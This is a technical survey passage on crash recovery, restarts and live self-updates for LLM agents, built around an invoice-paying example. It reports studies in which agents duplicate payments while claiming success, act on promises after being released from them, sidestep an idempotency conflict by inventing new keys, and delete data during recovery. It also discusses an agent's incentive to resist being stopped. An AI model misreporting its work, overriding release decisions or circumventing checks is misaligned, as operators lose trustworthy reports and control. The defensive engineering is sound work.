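Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, set out what the classical recovery methods assume and why agents break those assumptions:

| Method | How it works | What it assumes | Why it fails for agents |
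|---|---|---|---|
| Write-ahead log | Records each change before making it | Changes have a fixed structure and a known way to undo or redo them | An action can be any code the model writes, with no set way to undo it |
| Replicated state machine | Several machines run the same commands in the same order | Each machine has a full, separate copy of the state, and execution is deterministic | Agents act on one shared outside world, and their choices vary |
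| Checkpoint | Saves the state periodically and restores it after a failure | The state is local, and execution is deterministic | Nobody can save and restore the outside world, and choices vary |
| Durable workflow | Records the results of unpredictable steps and reuses them | A programmer has set out the steps, and how to compensate for each, in advance | The model picks each step as it goes, and nobody has defined how to undo it |

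LogAct uses parts of each method. Its driver calls the model and writes each proposed action to a shared log as an intention. Components called voters check the intention against rules or with another model. A decider then approves or rejects it, and an executor carries out approved actions and logs the results.

After a restart, the driver can replay its log exactly, because the log includes the model's outputs. The executor can't safely do the same, since repeating a command might repeat its effects. It aims for at-most-once execution, so it doesn't automatically repeat an interrupted action. It logs the restart, and the driver passes this to the model. The model then proposes ways to find out what happened, such as looking up payment K7 at the bank, and these proposals go through the voters like any other action.

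Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this kind of recovery on an agent that was computing checksums for 2,000 folders of code. They stopped it when it exceeded its time limit, after it had finished 1,184 folders. A second agent read the first one's logged intentions and counted the lines in its output file. It also noticed that the original code listed files very slowly. After 31 seconds of recovery, it processed the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds using a faster method.

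The result is encouraging, but it comes from one run of an easy case. The case was easy because the output file showed exactly how far the work had got, and computing a checksum twice does no harm. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that a model's investigation will return the system to a clean state. For the $240 payment, a fixed rule to look up K7 would be more dependable than letting the model decide what to check.

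Replaying a complete log restores the agent's mistakes along with its commitments, because it rebuilds the conversation that confused the model. A plain reboot avoids this because, as *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* points out, it is equivalent to restoring a checkpoint of the component's starting state. *AgentRewind* offers a compromise in which the agent can return to an earlier checkpoint with a short note on what it learned, such as which ideas turned out to be false. The system also restores the files and other parts of the environment it controls, but it can't reverse a payment.

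### Messages lost between a checkpoint and a crash

If the agent crashes after the manager's approval arrives but before saving it, the agent restored from the last checkpoint will still be waiting for the approval. Wiersdorf and Greenman (2025) dealt with this problem in Chorex, an extension of the Elixir language. A Chorex programmer writes one program describing how several processes exchange messages, and the compiler produces the code for each process, so every send in one process has a matching receive in another.

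The programmer can mark a block of this program as recoverable. Each process saves its state on entering the block. If one crashes, a monitor starts a replacement from the saved state, and all the processes go back and run an alternative block. Messages that arrived after the save are lost, but this does no harm because their senders were in the same block and go back as well. Chorex ensures that the senders are still in the block by making every process wait at the end of it until all the others have finished.

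How much checkpoints slow a program depends on how much state its processes have to save. A program based on a network server ran 1% slower with checkpoints. A program that made many nested calls inside its recoverable blocks took 6.76 times as long as it did without them.

Chorex's solution works only if every sender can roll back. The manager can't, and won't know that the approval was lost. The bank may not repeat its confirmation either, so messages from outside have to be stored durably before the agent processes them. In LogAct, people and other agents add their messages directly to the shared log, so an approval that arrives while the agent is down is still there when the driver restarts. This requires the log to run separately from the agent.

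### Killing an agent or letting it finish

Instead of killing a process at once, a supervisor can drain it first by giving it no new work and letting it finish what it has. Candea and colleagues tried a brief version of this on the auction site. When they restarted the component for browsing categories, an average of 20 requests failed. Asking customers' browsers to retry reduced this to 8. Waiting 200 milliseconds before the restart, so that some requests could finish, reduced it to zero. For the component that displays an item, the corresponding numbers were 23, 16 and 8.

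Draining also reduces the number of payments that someone has to investigate. Every kill between lines 43 and 44 leaves one, and waiting a few seconds for the bank's reply avoids most of them. The wait can let a long model call finish too, so the company doesn't lose a result it has already paid for.

But draining relies on the process to finish, and a faulty process may never do so. OpenClaw's safe restart, which gives up after five minutes, shows that a supervisor eventually has to kill the process. If the agent's records are correct only after a clean exit, that kill damages them. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* found this weakness in how agents release outside resources. Of 22 systems that create sandboxes or other billable resources, 14 either never release them or do so only in shutdown code, which doesn't run when the process is killed. The resources then keep running and adding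 charges after the agent has stopped.

Draining is thus best treated as a way to save work, with crash recovery as the underlying protection. A planned update can allow a short, fixed time for draining, but an emergency stop should skip it.

### Why crash-safety makes stopping cheap

An agent that loses nothing when killed is much easier to stop. If killing it would lose a day's work or corrupt the accounts, an operator who notices something odd has a reason to wait for more evidence, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime. If the agent can resume from its log, the operator can stop it first and investigate afterwards. A needless stop only delays the work, much like a needless microreboot on the auction site. The operator also doesn't need the agent's cooperation, since the off switch is outside the agent.

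Crash-safety might also weaken an agent's incentive to resist being stopped, because a pause would no longer destroy unfinished work. But it doesn't remove the incentive that Soares and colleagues described, because an agent that stays stopped won't finish its tasks, however good its records are.

The argument fails when stopping halfway is harmful. Suppose the invoice agent has to pay a foreign supplier by converting dollars to euros and then sending the euros. If the agent is killed between the two steps, the money is left in euros and the supplier is unpaid. The log records the remaining step, but nobody carries it out while the agent is stopped. Balakrishnan and colleagues give a similar example of a half-migrated database. In such cases, a person or a separate program needs a procedure for completing or reversing the action without restarting the agent.

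A killed process can also block others. In one experiment, Candea and colleagues had a component lock part of a database over a connection that it shared with another component. When they restarted only the first component, the connection stayed open and the lock remained until the database session timed out. Leases limit such delays, but other processes may still have to wait until the lease expires.

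Physical processes are even harder to handle because they continue while the software is down. A satellite is within Mercury's range for about 15 minutes at a time. If the antenna-tracking software takes too long to restart, the radio link breaks and the ground station loses the rest of the session. Candea and colleagues considered their method infeasible for some tightly connected systems, such as those that use constant feedback to control a process in real time. An agent that operates machinery needs a separate controller that can bring the machinery to a safe state after the agent is killed.

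Crash-only design also makes it easy to undo an operator's stop order by accident. Every start is a recovery, so any program that restarts the agent also resumes its unfinished payments. The stop order therefore has to be in the durable record too, where the supervisor reads it before starting anything.

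## How pending obligations are recorded and completed exactly once

It is safer to store each pending obligation as a separate record than to rely on a log of the agent's actions. A new process can read the record directly, but it would have to infer from the log what the agent still owes. That inference is easy to get wrong when a promise depends on something that hasn't happened yet, such as a manager's approval.

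### What an obligation record contains

Researchers who studied systems of cooperating software agents worked out a form for such records long before language models. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a commitment as

C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*).

Here *x* is the debtor, who has to act, and *y* is the creditor, who can expect the result. *G* is the group whose rules apply, and *p* is the discharge condition, the state of affairs that fulfils the commitment. Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, used a form with a trigger, C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), in which the debtor owes the consequent once the antecedent holds. For the invoice agent's $1,800 payment, a record that combines the two forms might look like this:

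| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The invoice agent, whichever version is running |
| Creditor | The company's accounts department |
| Condition | The manager has approved the payment, and it is Friday |
| Result owed | The supplier has received $1,800 for invoice 5521 |
| Rules that apply | The company's payment policy, including who may cancel |
| Status | Waiting for approval |

The record has to name the agent's role as the debtor. If it named version 1, the debt would belong to a program that no longer exists once version 2 replaces it. The result has to be a fact about the world, because Singh's discharge conditions hold or fail regardless of what any agent believes. If the bank never processed a payment, the obligation remains, even if the agent requested the payment or recorded it as paid.

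Singh also defined the operations that can change a commitment:

| Operation | Who can perform it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Usually the debtor | The agent accepts the bill |
| Discharge | The debtor, by bringing about the result | The supplier receives $1,800 |
| Cancel | The debtor, if the group's rules allow it | The agent gives up because the account is empty |
| Release | The creditor or the group | The accounts department withdraws the bill |
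| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Another agent takes over the payment |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | Another department becomes the creditor |

In the life cycle that Meneguzzi and colleagues describe, a debtor who cancels a commitment before its condition holds terminates it, but cancelling afterwards violates it. The invoice agent could therefore drop the payment on Wednesday without a violation, but not on Friday, when it had the approval. A commitment can also expire if its condition can no longer come true.

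A debtor that delegates a commitment remains ultimately responsible for it, according to Singh's course slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019). If the invoice agent hands a payment to a helper agent, the invoice agent should keep its own record open until the helper succeeds. Otherwise, the obligation is lost if the helper crashes.

A restart is none of these operations, so the status should be the same after it as before.

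Models handle changes to a commitment's status badly even without a restart. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a simulated team chat. The agent promised one person that it would do something once a condition was met, and someone later cancelled the request. Only the person who had received the promise, or someone authorised by that person or by company policy, could release the agent.

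Smaller models often carried out a promise after being validly released from it. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs after the creditor directly cancelled the promise. In the transcripts, it acknowledged the cancellation and then acted anyway a few turns later. Larger models tended to drop a promise when a colleague without authority told them to. gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83% of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 89%.

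Wei and colleagues then had the agent keep a ledger of its commitments. With four of the five models tested this way, the agent stopped carrying out promises it had been released from. An agent needs both the ledger and a release policy, because the ledger records each commitment's current status but not who may change it. gpt-6-luna handled 49% of cases correctly with a one-paragraph release policy alone and 83% with the policy and the ledger.

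### Writing the record before making the promise

Before the agent tells anyone that it will pay on Friday, it has to write the promise to the store and wait for confirmation. This applies the write-ahead rule to promises. If the agent promised first and crashed before writing, the accounts department would rely on a payment that no later version had a record of. In the safe order, a crash can leave a record of a promise that the agent never sent. Version 2 can send the message again, because a duplicate does no harm.

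The timer for Friday also has to be in durable storage, because the record of the obligation is useless if no process reads it that day.

The record should also set the payment's idempotency key in advance. If the agent derives the key from the invoice number, version 2 can work out the same key after a restart.

### Why checking before retrying isn't enough

Suppose the bank offers no keys, and version 2 finds the timed-out $240 request in the log. Version 2 can check the bank's list of payments and resend the request only if the payment isn't there. This works if the bank paid and the reply got lost, or if the request never arrived, but it fails if the request is still on its way.

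Kleppmann (2016) describes an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. Such delays are more likely to matter during a restart, because a quick supervisor can start version 2 while version 1's last request is still in transit.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that no amount of checking solves this problem without more information. Let *T* be the longest the agent takes to finish the task when the original request has been lost, and let *λ* be the longest delay before a completed payment appears in the bank's list. The paper's first proposition states that if the agent always finishes the task when the original request is lost, it will pay twice whenever that request takes effect more than *T* + *λ* after the timeout.

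The proof compares a request that the network has lost for good with one that will reach the bank later. Until the late request arrives, the agent sees the same timeout and the same list of payments in both cases. If the request is lost, the agent has to send another or the firm never gets its money. Because the agent's decisions depend only on what it can observe, it also sends another when the original is late. When the original then arrives, the bank pays again.

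With *T* at 60 seconds and *λ* at 30, a delay of two minutes is enough:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Version 1's request for $240 times out, and the agent restarts |
| 10:00:40 | Version 2 checks the bank's list and finds no payment |
| 10:00:50 | Version 2 sends a new request, and the bank pays $240 |
| 10:02:00 | Version 1's request arrives, and the bank pays another $240 |

A more capable model can't avoid this, because the information it needs hasn't yet appeared on any screen it can read. The agent can ask a person or leave the bill unpaid. If the bank guarantees that no request takes effect more than a time *Δ* after the timeout, the agent can also wait and get a reliable answer by checking *Δ* + *λ* after the timeout. Version 2 can calculate when to check only if version 1 recorded when the request timed out.

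The second proposition shows that reusing an idempotency key removes the problem. It assumes that the service acts on each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. If a request covers a batch of actions, the service must also resume an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then resend the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement.

The bank pays exactly once. The agent keeps retrying until the bank confirms, so the payment happens at least once, and it can't happen more than once because the original request, every retry and any copy the network makes all carry the same key.

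For the $240 payment, version 2 therefore resends under K7, the key in the log, without checking first. The guarantee depends on the bank keeping a record of K7 for as long as the agent might be down. If the agent stops retrying before the bank answers, the guarantee no longer holds and the obligation has to stay open.

Some services also check the contents of a repeated request. The simulated billing service in the study follows the payment company Stripe, which rejects a repeated key if the other details have changed. If version 2 misread dollars as cents and retried the payment as $2.40, such a service would refuse the retry.

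### Exactly-once tests on current models

The study tests these ideas with LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, mail and software deployment. LIMBO injects twelve kinds of fault and grades each run by comparing the task with a ledger of what the services did. The experiments cover 25,930 episodes with nine models, using three production harnesses and a minimal one.

After a lost reply, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. Two weaker models did so in 18%. When the request was still in flight, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, as the first proposition predicts. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, because that fault produces no error message and the agent has no reason to check.

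Some agents waited before retrying a late request, but all 123 that waited at least a minute still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose lists lag behind, and they timed their wait to let the list catch up, which doesn't help if the request itself hasn't landed. The strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of cases when a service gave them no way to check, and their duplicate rate with those services was less than half the rate for services with an up-to-date list.

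The study then changed the services so that every action that is unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Four models, one of them weak, ran with and without this change. Nobody told them to use the keys, but they attached one in 98% of the episodes with faults. Their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates with keys available everywhere |
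|---|---|---|
| Action completed, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Action completed, misleading server error | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in flight | 61% | 9% |
| Batch half completed | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that didn't use one key consistently. Agents retried late requests under the original key 432 times without a duplicate. In 56 other retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of those produced duplicates. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both actions happened twice.

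Waiting was a good substitute for keys only when the delay was short and predictable. When every late request was delayed by 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking completed 99% of tasks exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait raised the figure to only 84%, and the average episode took about 50 simulated minutes. When the harness attached keys automatically, 94% of tasks succeeded in an average of a minute and a half.

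A harness can also reduce exactly-once success by retrying on its own. When it resent failed requests before the model received any error, the success rate fell from 72% to 50%. Automatic retrying is a common default in client software, and a self-updating agent could switch it on by installing a new version of a library.

Agents seldom noticed their duplicates. In 90% of the 1,279 affected episodes in the main experiment, the agent reported completing the task. A completion report is therefore weak grounds for closing an obligation. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a life cycle in which such a report counts only as evidence, and the obligation stays open until the party that delegated the work has verified the result. To verify the $240, the accounts department could compare the invoice with the bank statement.

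LIMBO may understate how often an agent that restarts would duplicate requests. None of its twelve faults is a restart, so the agents could normally still see the key they had used. Each task also ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. With that instruction removed for six models, duplicates of late requests rose from 58% to 71%.

A model's decision to retry can also depend on where the harness places the error message in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models the same error text in different positions and found that the position affected what the models did next. A self-update that changes only where error messages appear could therefore change how often an agent repeats a payment.

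### When recovery does other kinds of harm

LIMBO counts duplicates after faults that its designers injected. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines failures that arose naturally in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate simulated apps. For example, a block of code might add an item to a shopping cart, create a delivery address and then fail while placing the order. The changes to the cart and address remain, but the agent sees an error, rewrites the block and runs it again.

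Trofimov and Novikov found 1,917 cases in recorded runs where failed code might have partly taken effect. They replayed a random sample of 200, comparing the databases before and after, and confirmed that this had happened in 145. They could determine what followed in 143 of these, and in 30 of the 143 the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighted to reflect the full set of cases, the estimated rate of such harm is 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

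Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated something. Four destroyed existing data, for example by emptying a cart the user had filled before the task began. The other six made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody asked for.

A monitor that looks for repeated calls can't detect a deletion or a wrong order that happens only once. One such rule found 75% of the duplications in the sample but only 41% of all the harm. If version 2 of the invoice agent deleted an unfamiliar ledger entry while tidying up after the restart, a duplicate detector would miss it.

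The study can't show that the failures caused all of this harm, since an agent can also order the wrong product without such a failure. Only nine of the 200 cases come from models released in 2026, and one configuration of gpt-oss-20b accounts for more than half of the 143. The 24.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would do harm. The finding that harm takes several forms depends less on the mix of models.

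Trofimov and Novikov also examined where an idempotency key should come from. In a pilot with 17 cases, they asked gpt-oss-20b to assign each operation an identifier. The model gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote the code, and harm didn't detectably decrease. Three times, the software reported a conflict with completed work, and the model got around it by choosing another identifier.

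LIMBO's models reused their keys far more reliably than gpt-oss-20b. They were mostly stronger, and they usually had to repeat one call, while gpt-oss-20b was rewriting a whole block of code. A restarted agent may be closer to gpt-oss-20b's situation. Trofimov and Novikov cite a crash experiment in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

They also considered computing the key from the contents of the call, so that identical calls get identical keys. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on which details had to match. But it would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 episodes, such as adding a product to the cart again after clearing it. If a firm sent the company two separate bills for $240, a key based on the recipient and the amount would block the second payment.

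The obligation record is a better source for the key. An invoice number, for example, distinguishes two bills for the same amount and stays the same across attempts at one bill, even if version 2 writes the request differently. The harness should attach the key itself so that the model can't replace it. Keys don't protect against a wrong first action. For that, Trofimov and Novikov recommend limiting what an agent may change during recovery and comparing the results with the task.

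### Compensating for half-finished work

Some obligations take several steps, and a later step may prove impossible after an earlier one has succeeded. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses this problem in databases. It proposes splitting a long transaction, which can block many short ones, into a sequence of smaller transactions called a saga. The database guarantees that either all of these succeed or compensating transactions make up for the completed ones.

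Temporal's *Saga Pattern* describes how programmers use the idea today. As each step completes, the program registers an action that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the program runs these actions in reverse order.

The invoice agent could use a saga to pay its foreign supplier. It converts dollars to euros and registers "convert back to dollars" as the compensation. If the supplier's bank then rejects the transfer, the agent converts the euros back. This doesn't fully undo the conversion, because the company has still paid the fees and the exchange rate may have changed.

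If the agent crashes after the conversion but before registering the compensation, the new process has no record that it has anything to reverse. Registering the compensation before the step avoids this, but then the new process may find a compensation for a step that never happened. It has to check whether the step took effect before running the compensation, which is the same problem as the timed-out request. The compensating action also needs its own idempotency key, or the money could be converted back twice after a second crash.

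Compensating for an error also doesn't erase it. LIMBO counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds the extra charge, because the customer still paid twice for a while. For an email sent in error, the only real compensation is an apology.

### Stopping an old copy from acting

Idempotency keys prevent two copies of an agent from making the same payment twice, but they don't stop an old copy from doing something the new one has decided against. Suppose version 1 freezes just before sending an $1,800 payment. The supervisor starts version 2, and the accounts department then withdraws the bill. When version 1 resumes, it sends the payment. The bank has no record of the key, so it accepts the payment.

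The usual way to ensure that only one copy acts is to give version 1 a lease on the right to make payments, which it has to keep renewing. Once the lease runs out, the supervisor can give the right to version 2.

Kleppmann explains that this isn't enough because a process can freeze for longer than its lease lasts, then carry on as if the lease were still valid. Checking the lease just before each payment doesn't help, because the process can freeze between the check and the payment. A delayed network message causes the same problem even if the process never freezes.

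The remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a copy gets the lease. The copy sends its number with every request, and the receiving system rejects any request whose number is lower than the highest it has seen. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 gets token 33 and then freezes. Client 2 gets token 34 and writes to storage. When client 1 resumes and tries to write with token 33, the storage system rejects the write.

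The receiving system has to check the version numbers. A bank is unlikely to check a customer's internal version numbers, but the company can route all payments through a small gateway that checks them and is the only system with the bank credentials. The numbers also have to keep increasing even if the machine issuing them fails, so Kleppmann recommends issuing them from an established coordination service such as ZooKeeper. Random identifiers are unsuitable because nobody can tell which of two is newer.

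In the example, the storage system rejects token 33 only after it has received token 34. If version 1 resumed before version 2 had sent anything, version 1's payment would go through. Version 2 should therefore register its token with the gateway as soon as it starts, before it reads the list of payments or accepts any changes to its obligations. The gateway will then reject any delayed request from version 1, so a payment missing from the gateway's records won't appear there later. This avoids the conditions of LIMBO's first proposition only up to the gateway, because a request already forwarded to the bank can still arrive late.

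Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect correctness. A simple lease is good enough for reminder emails, where it does little harm if two copies of an agent occasionally send the same one, but payments need a fencing token.

### Restart recovery in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, shows how a widely available product handles unfinished work. Its long-running process, called the gateway, connects chat services to the agent and stores its state in SQLite databases on disk. OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* lists what the databases contain:

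| Stored state | What happens after a restart |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | The conversation continues from the stored transcript |
| Interrupted turn in a main conversation | The gateway resumes it within seconds |
| Work by helper agents | The gateway resumes interrupted runs |
| Background tasks | The gateway recovers recorded results and marks tasks without a live process as lost |
| Outgoing messages | The gateway sends or retries them |
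| Scheduled jobs | The schedules continue |
| Follow-up to a restart that the agent requested | The gateway runs it once |

When an ordinary text message arrives in an existing conversation, the gateway uses a single database transaction to record the message and mark the conversation as running. It calls the model only after that, so a crash can't leave the agent working on an unrecorded request.

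Before a planned restart, the gateway drains for up to five minutes. During the drain, it rejects new messages with an explicit error, so the sender knows to try again. It marks the affected conversations for recovery before it aborts anything still running. A hard crash leaves no such marks, so the new gateway searches the databases for conversations that are listed as running but have no live process.

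If the agent requested the restart itself, perhaps to install an update, the gateway writes a record called a restart sentinel before it exits. The new gateway reads the sentinel, reports the outcome in the chat where the request came from, and starts any follow-up the agent asked for. An invoice agent could use the follow-up to go through its open obligations under version 2.

OpenClaw's gateway resumes an interrupted conversation by adding a message that tells the model about the restart and asks it to continue from the transcript. If the old process had finished a reply but not delivered it, the gateway includes the reply so that the model doesn't redo the work. Each interrupted conversation gets three attempts, and the count survives further restarts. OpenClaw deducts an attempt before starting it and restores it only if the gateway clearly refused the request, so an attempt with an uncertain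 result counts as used. After three attempts, the gateway closes the conversation until a person inspects or replaces it. Repeated attempts share a stored identifier, so a lost connection can't cause the same recovery to start twice.

The gateway closes a helper agent's run without resuming it if the interruption happened more than two hours ago. The age of the task doesn't matter, so a job that had been running all day is still eligible to resume if it stopped ten minutes ago. This cut-off prevents an assistant that was offline overnight from reviving stale work, but a payment doesn't stop being due after two hours. An invoice agent therefore needs to record its obligations separately from the runs that carry them out.

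After a restart, OpenClaw doesn't restore terminal sessions or replay input that the user cancelled. An interrupted scheduled job waits for its next scheduled time, which could be a week away for a weekly payment run. Approval requests that existed only in the old process are also lost, so the invoice agent would have to ask the manager again about the $1,800.

The hardest case is an action interrupted by a restart whose outcome is unknown. As documented in July 2026, when the gateway couldn't safely continue a conversation, it posted a notice asking the user to resend the request. By September, it instead resumed such conversations with only tools that are safe to use after a restart. The gateway doesn't automatically repeat the interrupted call or assume it succeeded, and the model can investigate and report what it finds.

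Conversations with the "Full Access" permission normally keep all their tools so that the model can finish the job. An invoice agent with this permission could resume seconds after the restart, check the bank's list for the $240 payment, find nothing because the request was still in flight, and pay again. OpenClaw's stored identifiers prevent duplicate recoveries and duplicate chat messages, but not duplicate payments. To prevent those, the payment tool has to send the bank the invoice's own key.

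## Moving live state from the old version to the new one

Version 2 can use a stored payment key or due date only if it interprets the record as version 1 did. This is rarely a problem after a crash, because the same program reads its own records. A self-update, however, can change a record's format, a field's meaning, or which part of the code enforces a rule. State transfer means converting the old version's state into a form the new version can use. An agent needs it whether it exits and reloads its state from disk or changes code while running. Changing code while running also requires deciding when to switch, because some work may be half finished.

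### Live code upgrade in Erlang

Erlang can replace a running program's code one module (a file of related functions) at a time. As Erlang/OTP's *Compilation and Code Loading* explains, the runtime can hold two versions of a module at once, called current and old. When a new version is loaded, it becomes current and the previous version becomes old. A process already running the old code keeps running it until it makes a fully qualified call, which names the module as well as the function, such as `ledger:loop()` instead of `loop()`. That call moves the process to the current code.

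That call changes the code but not the data. If version 2 of the invoice agent's ledger counts in cents, a ledger process that holds dollar amounts has to convert them first. Erlang/OTP's *Release Handling* describes the procedure:

1. The release handler, a process that installs upgrades, finds the processes that use the changed module. It does this by going through the supervision trees and reading the list of modules in each child specification.
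2. It suspends those processes so that they don't handle requests during the switch.
3. It loads the new module.
4. It has each suspended process call `code_change`, a function that the programmer writes. The function receives the old state and returns the new one. For the ledger, it would multiply every amount by 100.
5. It removes the old module and resumes the processes, which continue with the new code and the converted state.

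The procedure has some gaps. If a child specification doesn't list the module, the release handler misses that process, which can then run new code on unconverted data. A process that starts between steps 2 and 3 can run the old code. Unaffected processes keep working but may time out while waiting for a suspended one. The documentation therefore recommends changing code in small steps and keeping it backward compatible.

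Two quick updates in a row can also kill a process. When a third version of a module arrives, the runtime removes the oldest one and terminates any process still running it. A payment process waiting for a slow reply from the bank could survive one update and die in the next. The risk matters for an agent like Exo's, which edits itself sixteen times in one run. Slides from the Erlang Factory conference describe a "soft purge", which removes old code only if no process is still using it. A self-updating agent should use the soft purge and postpone its next update if the purge fails.

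Some experienced Erlang programmers avoid live upgrades for complicated systems. Wiger (2011), in *code_change in the large*, warned that live upgrades tend to force people to relax the tests that would show whether the upgrade worked. Wiger preferred to upgrade redundant machines, which leaves time for thorough consistency checks.

### When it is safe to switch

Switching at the wrong moment can cause an error even if both versions are correct and no data needs converting. Suppose version 1 adds each payment to a daily total when it sends the money, and version 2 adds it when it reads the bill. If the switch comes after version 1 reads a bill but before it pays, neither version counts the payment, and the agent can exceed its daily limit.

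Hayden, Smith and colleagues, in *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*, give a similar example in which a server counts one request twice. They measured how often such errors occur in three real server programs, using updates based on several years of releases. They ran the programs' test suites and applied each update at every distinct moment during each test, 14.2 million cases in all. They then compared rules for when an update may take effect:

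| Rule | Failed cases | Share of safe moments the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at any time | 1.87 million | 100% |
| Don't switch while a changed function is running | About 495 | 59% |
| Don't switch if the remaining old code would use anything whose type has changed | About 49,000 | 68% |
| Switch only at points that a programmer has chosen | 0 | 0.14% |

The programmers put their update points at the start of the loops that handle incoming requests, where little work is in progress. Waiting for one usually took less than a millisecond. No updates failed at these points, but they account for only about 17,700 cases. We would expect only about one failure in that many under the rule about running functions, so the result is weak evidence that the chosen points are safer than that rule. They are clearly safer than the rule about types, which would have produced about 100 failures.

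For the invoice agent, a good update point is just after the harness has logged a tool result and before it calls the model again. But a pause like this may not be enough to make an update safe when several components work on the same task. *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency* (Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues) describes a website whose portal gets a security token from a login service and passes it to a second service, which sends it back to the login service for verification. The login service is idle between issuing the token and verifying it. If it switches to a new encryption method then, it can't verify the token that its old version issued.

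In *The evolving philosophers problem*, Kramer and Magee (1990) developed a stricter condition called quiescence. A component is quiescent only once other components have finished every transaction they started that might need it. Components that depend on it must also hold back new work until the update is complete.

Quiescence is safe but slow. If paying an invoice counts as one transaction, the agent would have to wait until the manager approved the $1,800 and Friday came, and it couldn't accept new bills in the meantime. Baresi and colleagues propose a weaker condition, version consistency, under which each transaction and everything it sets off must use only the old version of a component or only the new one. Tracking this in their prototype slowed requests by 0.7% to 1.7%. An agent that can neither wait nor run both versions for a while has to convert its unfinished work.

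### How Kitsune converts a program's state

*Kitsune*, by Hayden, Smith and colleagues, updates running C programs. Unlike Erlang, it replaces the whole program at once. The programmer marks update points, usually at the start of long-running loops. When the program reaches one and an update is waiting, it jumps back to a small driver, which loads the new version into the same process and calls its main function.

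Kitsune keeps the old version's memory and connections in place while the new version converts the old data and goes to the loop where the old version stopped. It discards the old version only after the new one reaches the matching update point. Kitsune's 109-line driver is the only part of the program that can't change during a live update.

The programmer writes short conversion rules for data whose format has changed, and a tool turns them into code that finds and converts every affected item in memory. The tool rejects the rules if they omit a changed item, but the programmer can still write an incorrect conversion.

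Hayden and colleagues tested Kitsune on five widely used server programs. Each needed between 53 and 159 changed lines across all the versions they tried. The programs ran between 2.18% faster and 1.79% slower than the originals, which is within measurement noise. Most updates took less than 40 milliseconds, but a music server took about a second, mostly because Kitsune had to wait for sleeping threads to reach an update point. The researchers also updated a live relay in the Tor anonymity network several times while it carried up to 4,000 connections, without breaking any of them.

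Bazzi, Topp and Neamtiu argue in *How to Have Your Cake and Eat It Too* that an updatable program must in general have some overhead during normal running, whatever the mechanism. Kitsune's results are compatible with this, since measurement noise would hide a very small overhead. Either way, the overhead for an invoice agent is negligible next to the time a model call takes.

Kitsune can't supply information that the old version never recorded. In one of Hayden and colleagues' examples, version 1 of a database counts all requests together, and version 2 counts reads and writes separately. If version 1 has counted 100 requests, there is no record of how many were reads, so the suggested rule sets both new counters to 100, even though this is too high. That is harmless for statistics, but guessing wrong about a permission can cost money.

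### How an approval can lose its limit

Suppose version 1 of the invoice agent stores `approved: yes` next to the $1,800 bill. The manager approved only that amount, but no field records the limit. Version 1 enforces it in code by resetting `approved` to `no` whenever the bill changes.

Version 2 stores two fields for each approval. `approver` contains a name, and `up_to` contains a maximum amount or nothing. An empty `up_to` means the approval has no limit, which suits bills like rent that the manager has approved in advance. Because version 2 compares every payment with `up_to`, it no longer resets the approval when a bill changes.

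The old record has no field for a maximum, so a programmer or the agent itself might write this conversion:

```
if old.approved == "yes":
    new.approver = "manager"
    new.up_to = None
```

`None` means an empty value. The conversion type-checks because a name and an empty maximum are both valid, and version 2 pays the $1,800 correctly on Friday. But if the supplier sends a revised bill for $2,600 on Thursday, version 2 pays that without further approval, because the conversion has turned an approval for $1,800 into an approval for any amount.

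Two other conversions avoid this:

| Conversion | Original $1,800 bill | Revised $2,600 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Leave `up_to` empty | Paid | Paid without approval |
| Copy the bill's amount into `up_to` | Paid | Held until the manager approves it |
| Discard the old approval | Held until the manager approves it again | Held until the manager approves it |

Copying the amount is correct here only because version 1's reset rule ensures that the bill hasn't changed since the manager approved it. Without that rule, the amount in the record might not be the one the manager saw, and the agent should ask again. The name is a guess, since a deputy may have approved the bill. If the log contains the original message, the conversion should take both the name and the amount from it.

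Ordinary tests of version 2 wouldn't catch the error, because version 2 handles its own records correctly. A test that would catch it has to create an approval in version 1, convert it, change the bill, and check whether the agent pays. The same error can happen if the agent restarts and loads the old record from disk, so avoiding live upgrades doesn't prevent it.

### What counts as a correct update

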